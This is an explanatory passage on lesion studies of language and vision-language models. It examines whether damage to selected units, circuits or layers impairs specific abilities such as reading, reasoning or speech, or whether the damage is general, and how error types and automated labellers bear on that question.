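The additive model can't be exactly right. An intact network has lost nothing on any task, but the model would still predict a loss 10 points larger on reading than on puzzles. For lesions that differ a lot in severity, it may be more realistic to multiply severity by fragility. If reading is twice as fragile as puzzle-solving, a mild lesion might lower reading by 10 points and puzzles by 5, and a severe one might lower them by 40 and 20. The additive comparison then gives $(40 - 20) - (10 - 5) = 15$, although all the damage is general. Taking logarithms of the losses turns the product into a sum, so the same comparison on the logarithms gives zero.

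Han and colleagues' study of 46 tasks is the main example of the full design. In Qwen2.5-32B, they lesioned the units most important for one task and measured the losses on other tasks, both in the same domain (such as language) and in different domains.

| Share of units lesioned | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
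| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

The largest lesion is almost twice as selective as the smallest by the difference in percentage points, but only a fifth as selective by the ratio. Han and colleagues use the ratio and conclude that the most specialised units are at the top of the ranking. That is plausible, but the ratio also depends heavily on small losses in other domains, where a change of one point could halve it.

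As in a state-trace plot, a reversal between two lesions doesn't depend on the scale. In the invented table, lesioning the reading units harms reading more than lesioning the arithmetic units does (a loss of 32 against 25), but harms puzzle-solving less (10 against 15). There is no reversal between the reading units and the puzzle units, because lesioning the puzzle units harms both tasks more. A table with many lesions is more likely to include two of similar severity, which makes a reversal easier to find.

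### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues chose their domains to match four networks in the human brain. They used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object floats, and 9 social reasoning tasks, such as judging how someone feels. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

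They estimated the importance of each MLP unit as

$$\text{importance}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where the two $z$ values are the unit's activity on the two prompts, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative one. A unit scores highly if its activity differs between the prompts and the model's preference depends on that activity.

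In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the researchers took the top 0.1% of units for each task (1,311 to 2,523 units). They gave the model a different task and replaced the activity of those units with its values on the alternative prompt. They never tested a task on its own units, because those units were certain to matter for it. With 46 tasks, that left 46 × 45 = 2,070 combinations of lesion and task.

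Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

| Domain | Its units, its tasks | Its units, other tasks | Other units, its tasks | Limit for general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
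| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The last column applies the additive model. Without specific parts, the loss in the first column of figures would equal the sum of the next two, minus the average loss that the other domains' units cause on the other domains' tasks. That average is presumably not negative, so severity and fragility could explain at most the sum.

The losses in all four domains exceed the limit, but by very different amounts. The loss for language is about 24 times the limit, while the loss for social reasoning is only 2.2 points above it. Neither of the two comparisons that Han and colleagues tested for social reasoning was significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The limit is generous, so social reasoning may well have some units of its own, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other three domains.

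The overall average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. Some of the formal tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so it is not surprising that they share units.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which might lead a model to use the same units for them even if it did no reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the selection of units, but not the lesions, in GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both prompts, which makes one of them wrong.

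In GPT-2, tasks from the same domain shared 2.7 times as many units as tasks from different domains, compared with more than four times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the GPT-2 ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Shared vocabulary alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the grouping in the large models. The comparison is not decisive, though, because the method looks for units that separate the two answers, and there are few such units to find when a model gives the same answer twice.

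### Flipped answers and lost abilities

Swapped-in values add information as well as removing it, so a wrong answer in this study doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost an ability. If the model answers 102 to 86 + 15, it may have correctly added 86 and 16, with the 16 coming from the swapped-in values.

On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, this lesion is a dose of −1 instead of 0, and the difference can change whether an answer counts as right. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 3, of which the lesioned units supply 2. Removing their contribution (a dose of 0) leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but reversing it (a dose of −1) gives $1 - 2 = -1$, which makes the answer wrong.

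Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with two ordinary kinds of lesion, setting each unit's activation to its mean or to zero. These are the losses on tasks from the same domain.

| Domain | Opposite value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

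Between 57% and 88% of the loss disappears, so most of the loss in this model probably comes from pushing it towards the other answer. The effect is still selective, because with the ordinary lesions, losses across domains were between 0.3 and 1.3 points, and in every domain they were significantly smaller than the losses within it. These units therefore seem to matter more to their own domain, but the results don't show that removing them destroys a quarter of the model's ability there.

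Swapping values could also hide damage to other domains. If a unit has a value of 5 on both prompts of a grammar task, swapping leaves it at 5, so the lesion does nothing, even if the model depends on that unit for grammar. Zeroing the unit would reveal this. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the chosen units still barely affected other domains, so this problem doesn't explain the low losses there.

The formula for importance limits what the study can show about shared units. It gives a score of zero to any unit with the same value on both prompts, so the lesion never includes units that support every task steadily. The study is good evidence that different domains use different units to distinguish one answer from another, but the rest of the processing might be largely shared.

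### Units chosen by a localiser

Choosing units in a different way gives less clear-cut results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a localiser from brain imaging, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They ranked the coordinates of the running total after each block by how much more strongly each responded to the sentences than to the made-up words, then zeroed the top 0.125% to 1% in ten models.

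Even the smallest lesion, which would be about 164 units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The effect was 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large, compared with 0.1 for random lesions of the same size. After losing 1% of its language-selective units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but after a random lesion it finished the sentence normally.

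This shows that the choice of units matters, but not that the damage is limited to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the lesioned model can't understand its input and so can't do any task given in words. In the additive model, that would be a very severe lesion, regardless of its specific part. But lesioning the language units in Han and colleagues' study hardly affected reasoning. The two studies probably lesioned different things. A model can still understand a question about physics after losing the ability to choose between "is" and "are", but not after losing the ability to process sentences.

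Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest another explanation for the language deficit. A few units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them severely damages the model. The localiser might have picked these units because their responses are so large. Size alone wouldn't get a unit picked, though, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked the units by a t-statistic, and multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 doesn't change its $t$. A unit with unusually large values could still rank highly if it reliably responded more to sentences, so the lesion is worth repeating with such units left intact.

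AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed results when they looked for reasoning and social units. Their reasoning localiser compared hard sums with easy ones, and their social localiser compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Lesioning the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference. They report significant effects in those models, but they had grouped the models by outcome, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

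A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models and had more discouraging results. Lesioning the top 1% of units from either localiser did not harm the matching tasks significantly more than lesioning random units. On a mathematics benchmark, lesioning the units that the localiser ranked lowest did the most harm. On all three social benchmarks, lesioning units from the mathematics localiser did more harm than lesioning units from the social one.

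That last result isn't enough on its own to rule out selective social units. In the invented table, too, the puzzle units harm reading more than the reading units do, yet the reading units are selective. The mathematics lesion may have been more severe. To check, Jamaa and colleagues would also have needed to test the social lesion on the mathematics benchmarks, which would have completed the two-by-two table. Lesioning the units these localisers picked did no more harm than lesioning random units, which is better evidence that the localisers didn't find the right ones.

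### Keeping a few connections and disabling the rest

A lesion tests whether a task needs certain units. Hanna and colleagues instead tested whether a small part of the model is enough for a task. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for a circuit for each task. A circuit is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carries values from an alternative prompt. They then checked whether the circuit for one task could perform another.

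Let $m$ be the intact model's preference for the right answer, $m_\varnothing$ its preference when every connection carries the alternative values, and $m_C$ its preference when only the circuit is intact. The circuit's faithfulness to the task is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

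Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with those for functional tasks, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional circuits. Two formal circuits typically shared 15% of their combined connections, while a formal and a functional circuit shared 11%.

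The cross-task test separated the groups better. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. When the researchers sorted the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. Still, a median of 0.11 means that a formal circuit usually recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, which is hard to reconcile with a single language system.

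Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, and most of the connections that all the circuits shared ran from one MLP to another. This doesn't contradict the separate MLP units that Han and colleagues found, because one MLP contains thousands of units. But the overlap makes it more likely that tasks share processing that Han and colleagues' lesions would have missed.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same method but controlled the wording of the tasks more tightly. They gave five models sums in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"), and also asked the models to spell out the same expressions without calculating them. The circuits for the two kinds of sum were similar, but the circuit for spelling out an expression differed from the circuit for calculating it. The circuits therefore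 depended more on the task than on how the prompt was written.

A similar control would improve the 46-task study. Seven of its nine physical tasks give two worked examples followed by a new case, so units that handle this layout could be mistaken for units for physical reasoning. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, which might help explain why lesions targeting other domains hurt the physical and social tasks most.

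Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic and language circuits could rarely do each other's tasks. They also give two warnings that apply to any such table. The first is that two circuits can share few connections and still depend on each other, if those few have a large effect on performance. The second is that dividing by a small number can inflate a score. If a circuit recovers only 10% of the performance on its own task and another circuit recovers 8%, the second scores 0.8 relative to the first, which looks like excellent transfer even though both circuits barely work.

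### The same table in every layer

None of these studies compares the specific part of a lesion's effect from one layer to the next, but an older study of a vision network came closer. In 2022, Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, without designing it to separate the two. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which reuses the network, says it was trained on 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of object. Dobs and colleagues lesioned the units most important for faces and those most important for objects in layers throughout the network, and tested both tasks each time. The early layers did general visual processing for both tasks, while the final stages had parts dedicated to faces, according to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*.

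Researchers could run the same kind of test on a vision-language model. They would use the matched pair of tasks described earlier, judging whether a letter string is a real word and judging whether a silhouette is a real object.

| What varies | Choices |
|---|---|
| Layer | vision encoder, projection layer, decoder attention, decoder MLPs |
| Units lesioned | selective for reading, selective for silhouettes, random |
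| Task | reading, silhouettes |
| Lesion size | five sizes, from nearly harmless to disabling |

The researcher should choose both selective sets by the same method and test them on items not used to choose them. Each layer then has its own small table. These invented losses are for two layers, at lesion sizes that do about equal harm to a neutral task such as describing photographs.

| Layer | Units lesioned | Loss on reading | Loss on silhouettes |
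|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Reading | 30 | 28 |
| | Silhouettes | 27 | 29 |
| | Random | 12 | 11 |
| Decoder MLPs | Reading | 30 | 5 |
| | Silhouettes | 10 | 20 |
| | Random | 8 | 5 |

Removing the reading units lowers reading by 30 points in both layers. In the encoder, the comparison between the two selective sets gives $(30 - 28) - (27 - 29) = 4$, so nearly all of the loss is general. In the decoder MLPs, it gives $(30 - 5) - (10 - 20) = 35$. Each comparison stays within one layer, so it doesn't matter if lesions are more severe or reading is more fragile in one layer than in another.

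The random lesions show how much each set of units contributes. In the decoder MLPs, lesioning random units lowers performance on reading by 3 points more than performance on silhouettes. Lesioning the reading units widens that difference to 25 points, so they account for 22 of the 35 points, and the silhouette units account for the other 13. Without the random lesions for comparison, a layer that contained only silhouette-selective units could seem to contain reading units as well.

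Testing several sizes guards against the problem of scale, because a peculiar curve is a less likely explanation if the specific part is positive at every size, in both points and log-odds. The researcher can also plot every lesion from every layer on one state-trace plot and look for reversals. If the decoder results resemble the invented ones, reversals should be easy to find, since lesioning the reading units leaves performance worse on reading and better on silhouettes than lesioning the silhouette units does.

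The experiment is practical to run. With 20 random sets for every layer and size, it needs 4 × 5 × 22 = 440 lesions. Using all 20 only at the size chosen for the main comparison, and one random set at each of the other sizes, reduces that to 136. The computing time saved would be well used on a second reading task, such as copying out a word, because with only one reading task the researcher couldn't tell whether the units serve reading or just the judgement that a string is a word.

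## Can the kind of error reveal general damage?

On ROAR, the reading test, a blank answer and a considered mistake both score zero. Honarmand and colleagues include a table with examples of the lesioned model's wrong answers, sorted into blanks, misclassifications, over-interpretations, hedges and gibberish. They don't report how often each type occurred, which could change whether the impairment is judged selective or general.

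Suppose two lesions each leave the model with 65 right answers out of 100.

| | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 65 |
| Misclassified | 33 | 3 |
| Hedged | 1 | 2 |
| Blank or gibberish | 1 | 30 |

After lesion A, the model gives a usable answer to 98 words and gets 66% of them right, which isn't far above guessing. After lesion B, it gives a usable answer to only 68 words but gets 96% of them right. The words it answers after lesion B may be easier, but if each unusable answer earns half a point, as a guess would on average, the model still scores 81 after lesion B and 66 after lesion A. Lesion A impairs the model's ability to recognise that a string is a word, whereas lesion B mostly stops it from answering, so calling lesion B's effect a reading deficit would be misleading.

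Misclassifications also come in two kinds, because the model can reject a real word or accept a made-up one. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two apart from a general leaning towards one answer with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of real words the model calls real, $F$ is the share of made-up words it calls real, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the model misclassifies 33 words out of 100, half of them real. If it rejects 17 real words and accepts 16 made-up ones, $d'$ is 0.88. If it rejects one real word and accepts 32 made-up ones, $d'$ is 1.70. In the second case the lesion has left more of the ability intact and has made the model readier to answer "real". Over-interpretations, which are presumably answers that find a meaning in a made-up string, would point towards that case.

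### A comparison within one task

Error types can also test for general damage without a control task. Under the general-damage hypothesis, the remaining capacity $r$ determines the share of every type of answer, including correct ones. If accuracy always rises with capacity, two lesions that leave the same accuracy must also leave the same $r$, and therefore the same mixture of errors. Lesions A and B leave the same accuracy but different mixtures of errors, so the loss of a single capacity can't explain both. The share of a particular error, unlike accuracy, doesn't have to change in one direction with capacity. For example, misclassifications could rise and then fall as damage increases if mild damage caused misclassifications and severe damage caused blanks.

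This comparison has the same weakness as a reversal on a state-trace plot, since the second quantity could be another form of general damage. No single type of error identifies general damage by itself. A lesion that removed something the model needs only for writing sentences would produce gibberish, even though the damage was selective. Conversely, Bullinaria's small networks gave confident wrong answers after losing one heavily weighted unit that served many items.

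### A class for machine breakdown

Lesioned language models often fail in ways that patients don't, for instance by repeating a fragment of a word until the answer ends. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier with a separate class for such output, called "model scrambles". Its training set contains 259 scrambled answers, nearly all from lesioned models, and 2,584 transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The other four classes are healthy speech, Broca's aphasia (effortful and ungrammatical), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but nearly empty of meaning), and a combined class for two other types of aphasia.

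They then used the classifier to search for lesions. For each model, they switched off each attention head on its own and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier gave to the intended type of speech in the resulting answer. They switched off more and more heads in that order until the probability passed 50%, then restored any heads that weren't necessary for the effect. In Llama-2-13B-chat, a lesion of 101 heads reduced the whole Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this an 89% probability of being Broca's aphasia.

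A model might produce such an answer because it has lost its knowledge of the story, rather than its ability to tell it. The researchers therefore also asked each lesioned model whether it knew the story of Cinderella, and rejected the lesion if it answered no. They dropped this check for one model that answered no even when intact. The lesioned Llama model answered yes. The control is sensible but weak, because a model that answers yes to everything would pass.

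The search produced the intended type of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, or aphasia of any type). Methods guided by statistics from the patients' transcripts succeeded in 2 to 10 of the 42. This gap overstates the search's advantage, because the same classifier guided the search and judged the results. Its label was also the search's stopping criterion, like the 65% threshold on ROAR. Better evidence comes from human experts, who agreed with the classifier's label on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

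The older methods show why a classifier needs a class for breakdown. One of them compares a lesioned model's words with those of each group of patients and picks the closest group. It assigned Broca's aphasia to a model that answered the sandwich question with an advertisement ending "Click Here To Buy Now!", and also to an undamaged model telling the story of Cinderella. The new classifier labelled 35 of the 47 final answers from this method as scrambles.

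### The same lesion on another task

If a lesion removed something that grammatical speech depends on, the model's speech should be ungrammatical on other topics too. Of the 54 successful lesions the researchers found in 11 models, only one also produced its intended type of speech on the other narrative. The lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in one of 184 answers to new prompts.

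On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the lesioned models got a median of 4 right, compared with 8.5 for the intact ones. On multiple-choice questions about world history, where guessing gives 25%, the Llama-2 models fell from about 70% to between 20% and 27%. These included Llama-2-13B-chat with the lesion that left it saying it knew Cinderella, which also cut its score on the short questions from 8 to 2. The damage looked like a specific disorder of speech on the Cinderella prompt, but it looked general on these other tests.

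A few lesions had the opposite problem. Switching off a single head in Pythia-6.9B gave its Cinderella story a 96% probability of being aphasic, but hardly changed anything else the researchers measured. This is neither general damage nor much of a language deficit. Each lesioned model gave one answer per prompt and always chose its most probable next token, so a small disturbance can change the rest of the answer. A search through a thousand heads is likely to find some whose removal happens to make the answer look aphasic.

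The lesions for different disorders also overlapped. Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model and task shared 517 heads in total, compared with 165 expected by chance. Part of this overlap arose because the search method added heads with no measurable effect in a fixed order, but the overlap remained after the researchers excluded those heads. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually also made the answer more Wernicke-like.

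### Undoing a lesion

Another possible test of selectivity is to reverse the damage. If a lesion pushed the model's activity towards a particular disorder, removing that push should restore normal speech, and removing something unrelated should not. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports such a test. The researchers ran patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts through each intact model and took the difference between the average activity for the two groups. This difference is a direction $v$ in the running total that passes from block to block. In the lesioned model, they removed the component along that direction after every block:

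$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

Removing the intended direction undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but removing a random direction undid 50 or 51, so the result is not strong evidence that the choice of direction mattered. A gentler version, which added a push against the disorder at one layer, succeeded 95% of the time with the intended direction and 91% with random ones.

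This is partly because a lesion counted as undone whenever the classifier no longer found the intended type, whatever replaced it, and 52 of the 53 new answers were scrambles. The search had also reduced most lesions until restoring any one head would bring the probability back to 50% or below. Almost any disturbance will push an answer that close to the threshold below it.

A stricter test is whether the model recovers. The researchers gave all the lesioned heads their normal outputs while the model read the prompt, but kept them switched off while it wrote. The median score on the 15 short questions rose from 4 to 8, close to the intact model's 8.5. Restoring the best single head they tried raised it only to 5.5. Counting right answers distinguishes repair from a change of symptoms, which the classifier's label alone can't do. In the reading study, a similar repair should count only if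 it returns ROAR scores to normal and random changes of the same size don't.

Adding a direction to an intact model gave a cleaner result than lesioning or undoing. Two experts labelled answers to prompts the researchers had not used to choose the layer or the strength of the added direction. These counts show how many answers received each label from at least one expert.

| Direction added | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
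|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This is a reversal between two kinds of error, and it persisted on new prompts. But adding a direction supplies information taken from patients' speech, so the model may have imitated that speech. The result shows that the model can represent the two ways of speaking separately, but not whether it uses separate components to avoid them.

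### Symptoms after attention and MLP lesions

A researcher can damage every part of a model in turn and record all the symptoms, instead of searching for a particular disorder. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this in five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed weights rather than units in seven matrices per layer, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP (gate, up and down). They zeroed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, invented words and false starts. The damaged models produced 112,426 scored outputs.

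MLP lesions caused slightly more symptoms than attention lesions, an average of 1.45 per answer against 1.35. To compare the mixtures, Roll and colleagues treated the symptom rates as coordinates and measured the distance between the two averages:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(p_k^{\text{MLP}} - p_k^{\text{attention}}\right)^2}.$$

The distance between MLP and attention lesions was 3.7 percentage points. It was 4.6 points when each MLP lesion was paired with the attention lesion in the same model and layer, and at the same severity, that had the most similar total number of symptoms, so the difference was not just because one kind of lesion did more harm. Of the 35 ways to divide seven matrices into groups of three and four, the division into MLP and attention gave the largest distance.

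This is essentially the single-task comparison described earlier, with total symptoms in place of accuracy. It supports a difference in kind between MLP damage and attention damage, which agrees with the contrast between layers in the reading study, but the effect is small. Given the symptom profile of one lesion in a model it had not been trained on, a classifier identified the kind of damage correctly only 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In one model, the profile moved by 13.5 points on average when a different random 75% of the same matrix was zeroed, and by 17.3 when the lesion was in an MLP matrix instead of the key matrix. Most of the distance between two individual lesions could therefore come from which weights were zeroed, so a profile is informative only when averaged over many lesions.

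Roll and colleagues also compared complete lesions of one type of matrix with random lesions of the same number of weights. Zeroing the key matrices in Gemma's first 13 layers cut its answers to about a tenth of their normal length, while the random lesions left the length unchanged. Zeroing the gate matrices in those layers reduced the answers to punctuation marks, while the random lesions did not. But the random lesions did less harm, so this comparison doesn't show that the two lesions cause different kinds of damage.

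### A weak resemblance to patients

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 speech samples, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia, in the same way as the models' answers. The meaning was unclear in 45% of the human samples and 14% of the models' answers. Trouble finding words appeared in 22% and 0.3% respectively, but repetition appeared in 11% and 43%.

The closest match was between anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words, and lesions of the key matrix. Their profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same shape. This was the only match that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the resemblance means little, because the same lesions had a similarity of 0.70 with healthy speakers.

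Many of the models' symptoms weren't caused by the lesions. When the models wrote a few sentences on a topic, repetition, stock phrases and drifting off the subject averaged 33.4% after lesions and 32.3% before them. Versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than versions without that training. Researchers therefore have to subtract the intact model's errors before interpreting an error profile as the effect of damage. The same applies to ROAR, where the intact model's few mistakes might already be mostly hedges or over-interpretations.

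### Different errors at different depths

Picture naming is closer to the reading study because the model has to look at an image and the answer is a single word. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model whose decoder has 40 layers. They added random noise to the weights of one decoder layer at a time, leaving the encoder and projection layer intact. They then tested the model on 158 pictures that it had named correctly before the damage. A classifier sorted the responses into seven types, including related words ("moth" for a butterfly), similar-sounding words ("buttercup"), invented words ("flitterfly") and no response.

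Damage in the first ten layers mostly produced no response. Related words appeared mainly after damage in layers 17 to 29, and invented words after strong damage in about the last dozen layers. Accuracy also depended heavily on depth, averaging 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. Therefore, some of the change in error type could reflect how severe the damage was.

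The order in which errors appeared is harder to explain by damage to one shared capacity. As damage to the last ten layers increased, correct answers were replaced first by related words and then by invented ones. Damage to the first ten layers quickly led to invented words or no response. If lesions to these two groups of layers left accuracy equal but produced different mixtures of errors, damage to one shared capacity could not explain both results. The published maps compare layers at equal noise rather than equal accuracy, but the data needed to compare them at equal accuracy should already exist.

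Roll and colleagues also found a depth effect, but a different one. In their models, missing function words and oversimplified sentences peaked when the damage was in the first layers, problems with meaning when it was in the first half, and false starts and sound-like errors when it was about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. Invented words peaked with damage in the first half, whereas in LLaVA they came mostly from damage in the last third. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage. Roll and colleagues also scaled each symptom to its own highest rate, which gives even a very rare symptom a visible peak. The kind of error probably depends on depth, but nobody can yet infer a lesion's depth from the errors it causes.

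Yang and colleagues then matched the model's errors to those of 278 people with aphasia. For 97.8% of them, some lesion reproduced the number of responses in at least six of the seven categories, within the variation expected if the person retook the test. But the researchers chose each match from 200,000 runs. When they used each setting's median over 50 random draws of noise, the figure fell to 55.8%. They warn that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. The matches are weak evidence even of similar damage, because there were so many runs to choose from.

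The mismatch between the model's errors and people's is more informative. Similar-sounding real words made up about 38% of responses from the people who produced them most, but at most 8.4% of the model's responses, even when the most susceptible layer was lesioned. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound. Errors that no lesion can produce are therefore evidence about the intact system that accuracy can't provide.

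### Who labels the errors

All three studies used software to label most of the errors, and each labeller has its own weaknesses. The classifier in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* sometimes mistook short answers for effortful speech. It gave "I don't know, but it's a good one!" a 58% probability of being Broca's aphasia, though the sentence is fluent and grammatical. One of its 14 hand-built features counts words ending in "-ly" as adverbs, but 73% of those words in the sandwich transcripts were "jelly".

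Labellers can also fail on unfamiliar material. This classifier recognised 254 of 255 scrambled answers that were held out from its training data but came from the same two models as its training examples. Experts identified 77 scrambled answers from models with an added direction, of which the classifier recognised 51 and a language model used as a judge recognised 23. If a labeller mistakes breakdown for a human-like error, general damage will look like a specific disorder.

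High agreement between labellers can be misleading when most symptoms are rare. In the study by Roll and colleagues, a second language model, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of labels. The usual correction for chance is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They report $\kappa = 0.455$, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement. On one balanced set of outputs, both judges found that attention and MLP lesions differed by 9 to 10 points, but they disagreed about how. Their two patterns of difference had a cosine similarity of −0.38, so symptoms that one judge linked to MLP lesions tended to be ones the other linked to attention. A third judge, a Qwen model, hardly agreed with Gemini beyond chance ($\kappa = 0.026$). The finding that the two kinds of lesion differ is therefore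 safer than any description of the difference.

Counting symptoms from a list can even rank lesions in the wrong order of severity. The gate lesion reduced Gemma's answers to punctuation marks, which contain no wrong words to count. In one scoring, 90% of these answers had at least one symptom, compared with 97% after random lesions of the same size, which left the model writing at length.

The reading study could avoid most of these problems, because ROAR answers are short and each word is already known to be real or pseudo. A simple program could pick out blanks, strings in the wrong script and clear answers of "real" or "pseudo", leaving only hedges and over-interpretations for people to read. With 20 runs of 100 words and a score of about 62%, the word-selective lesion produced roughly 760 wrong answers. Two people could label all of them, mixed with answers from the intact model and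 the random lesions, without knowing the source of each answer.
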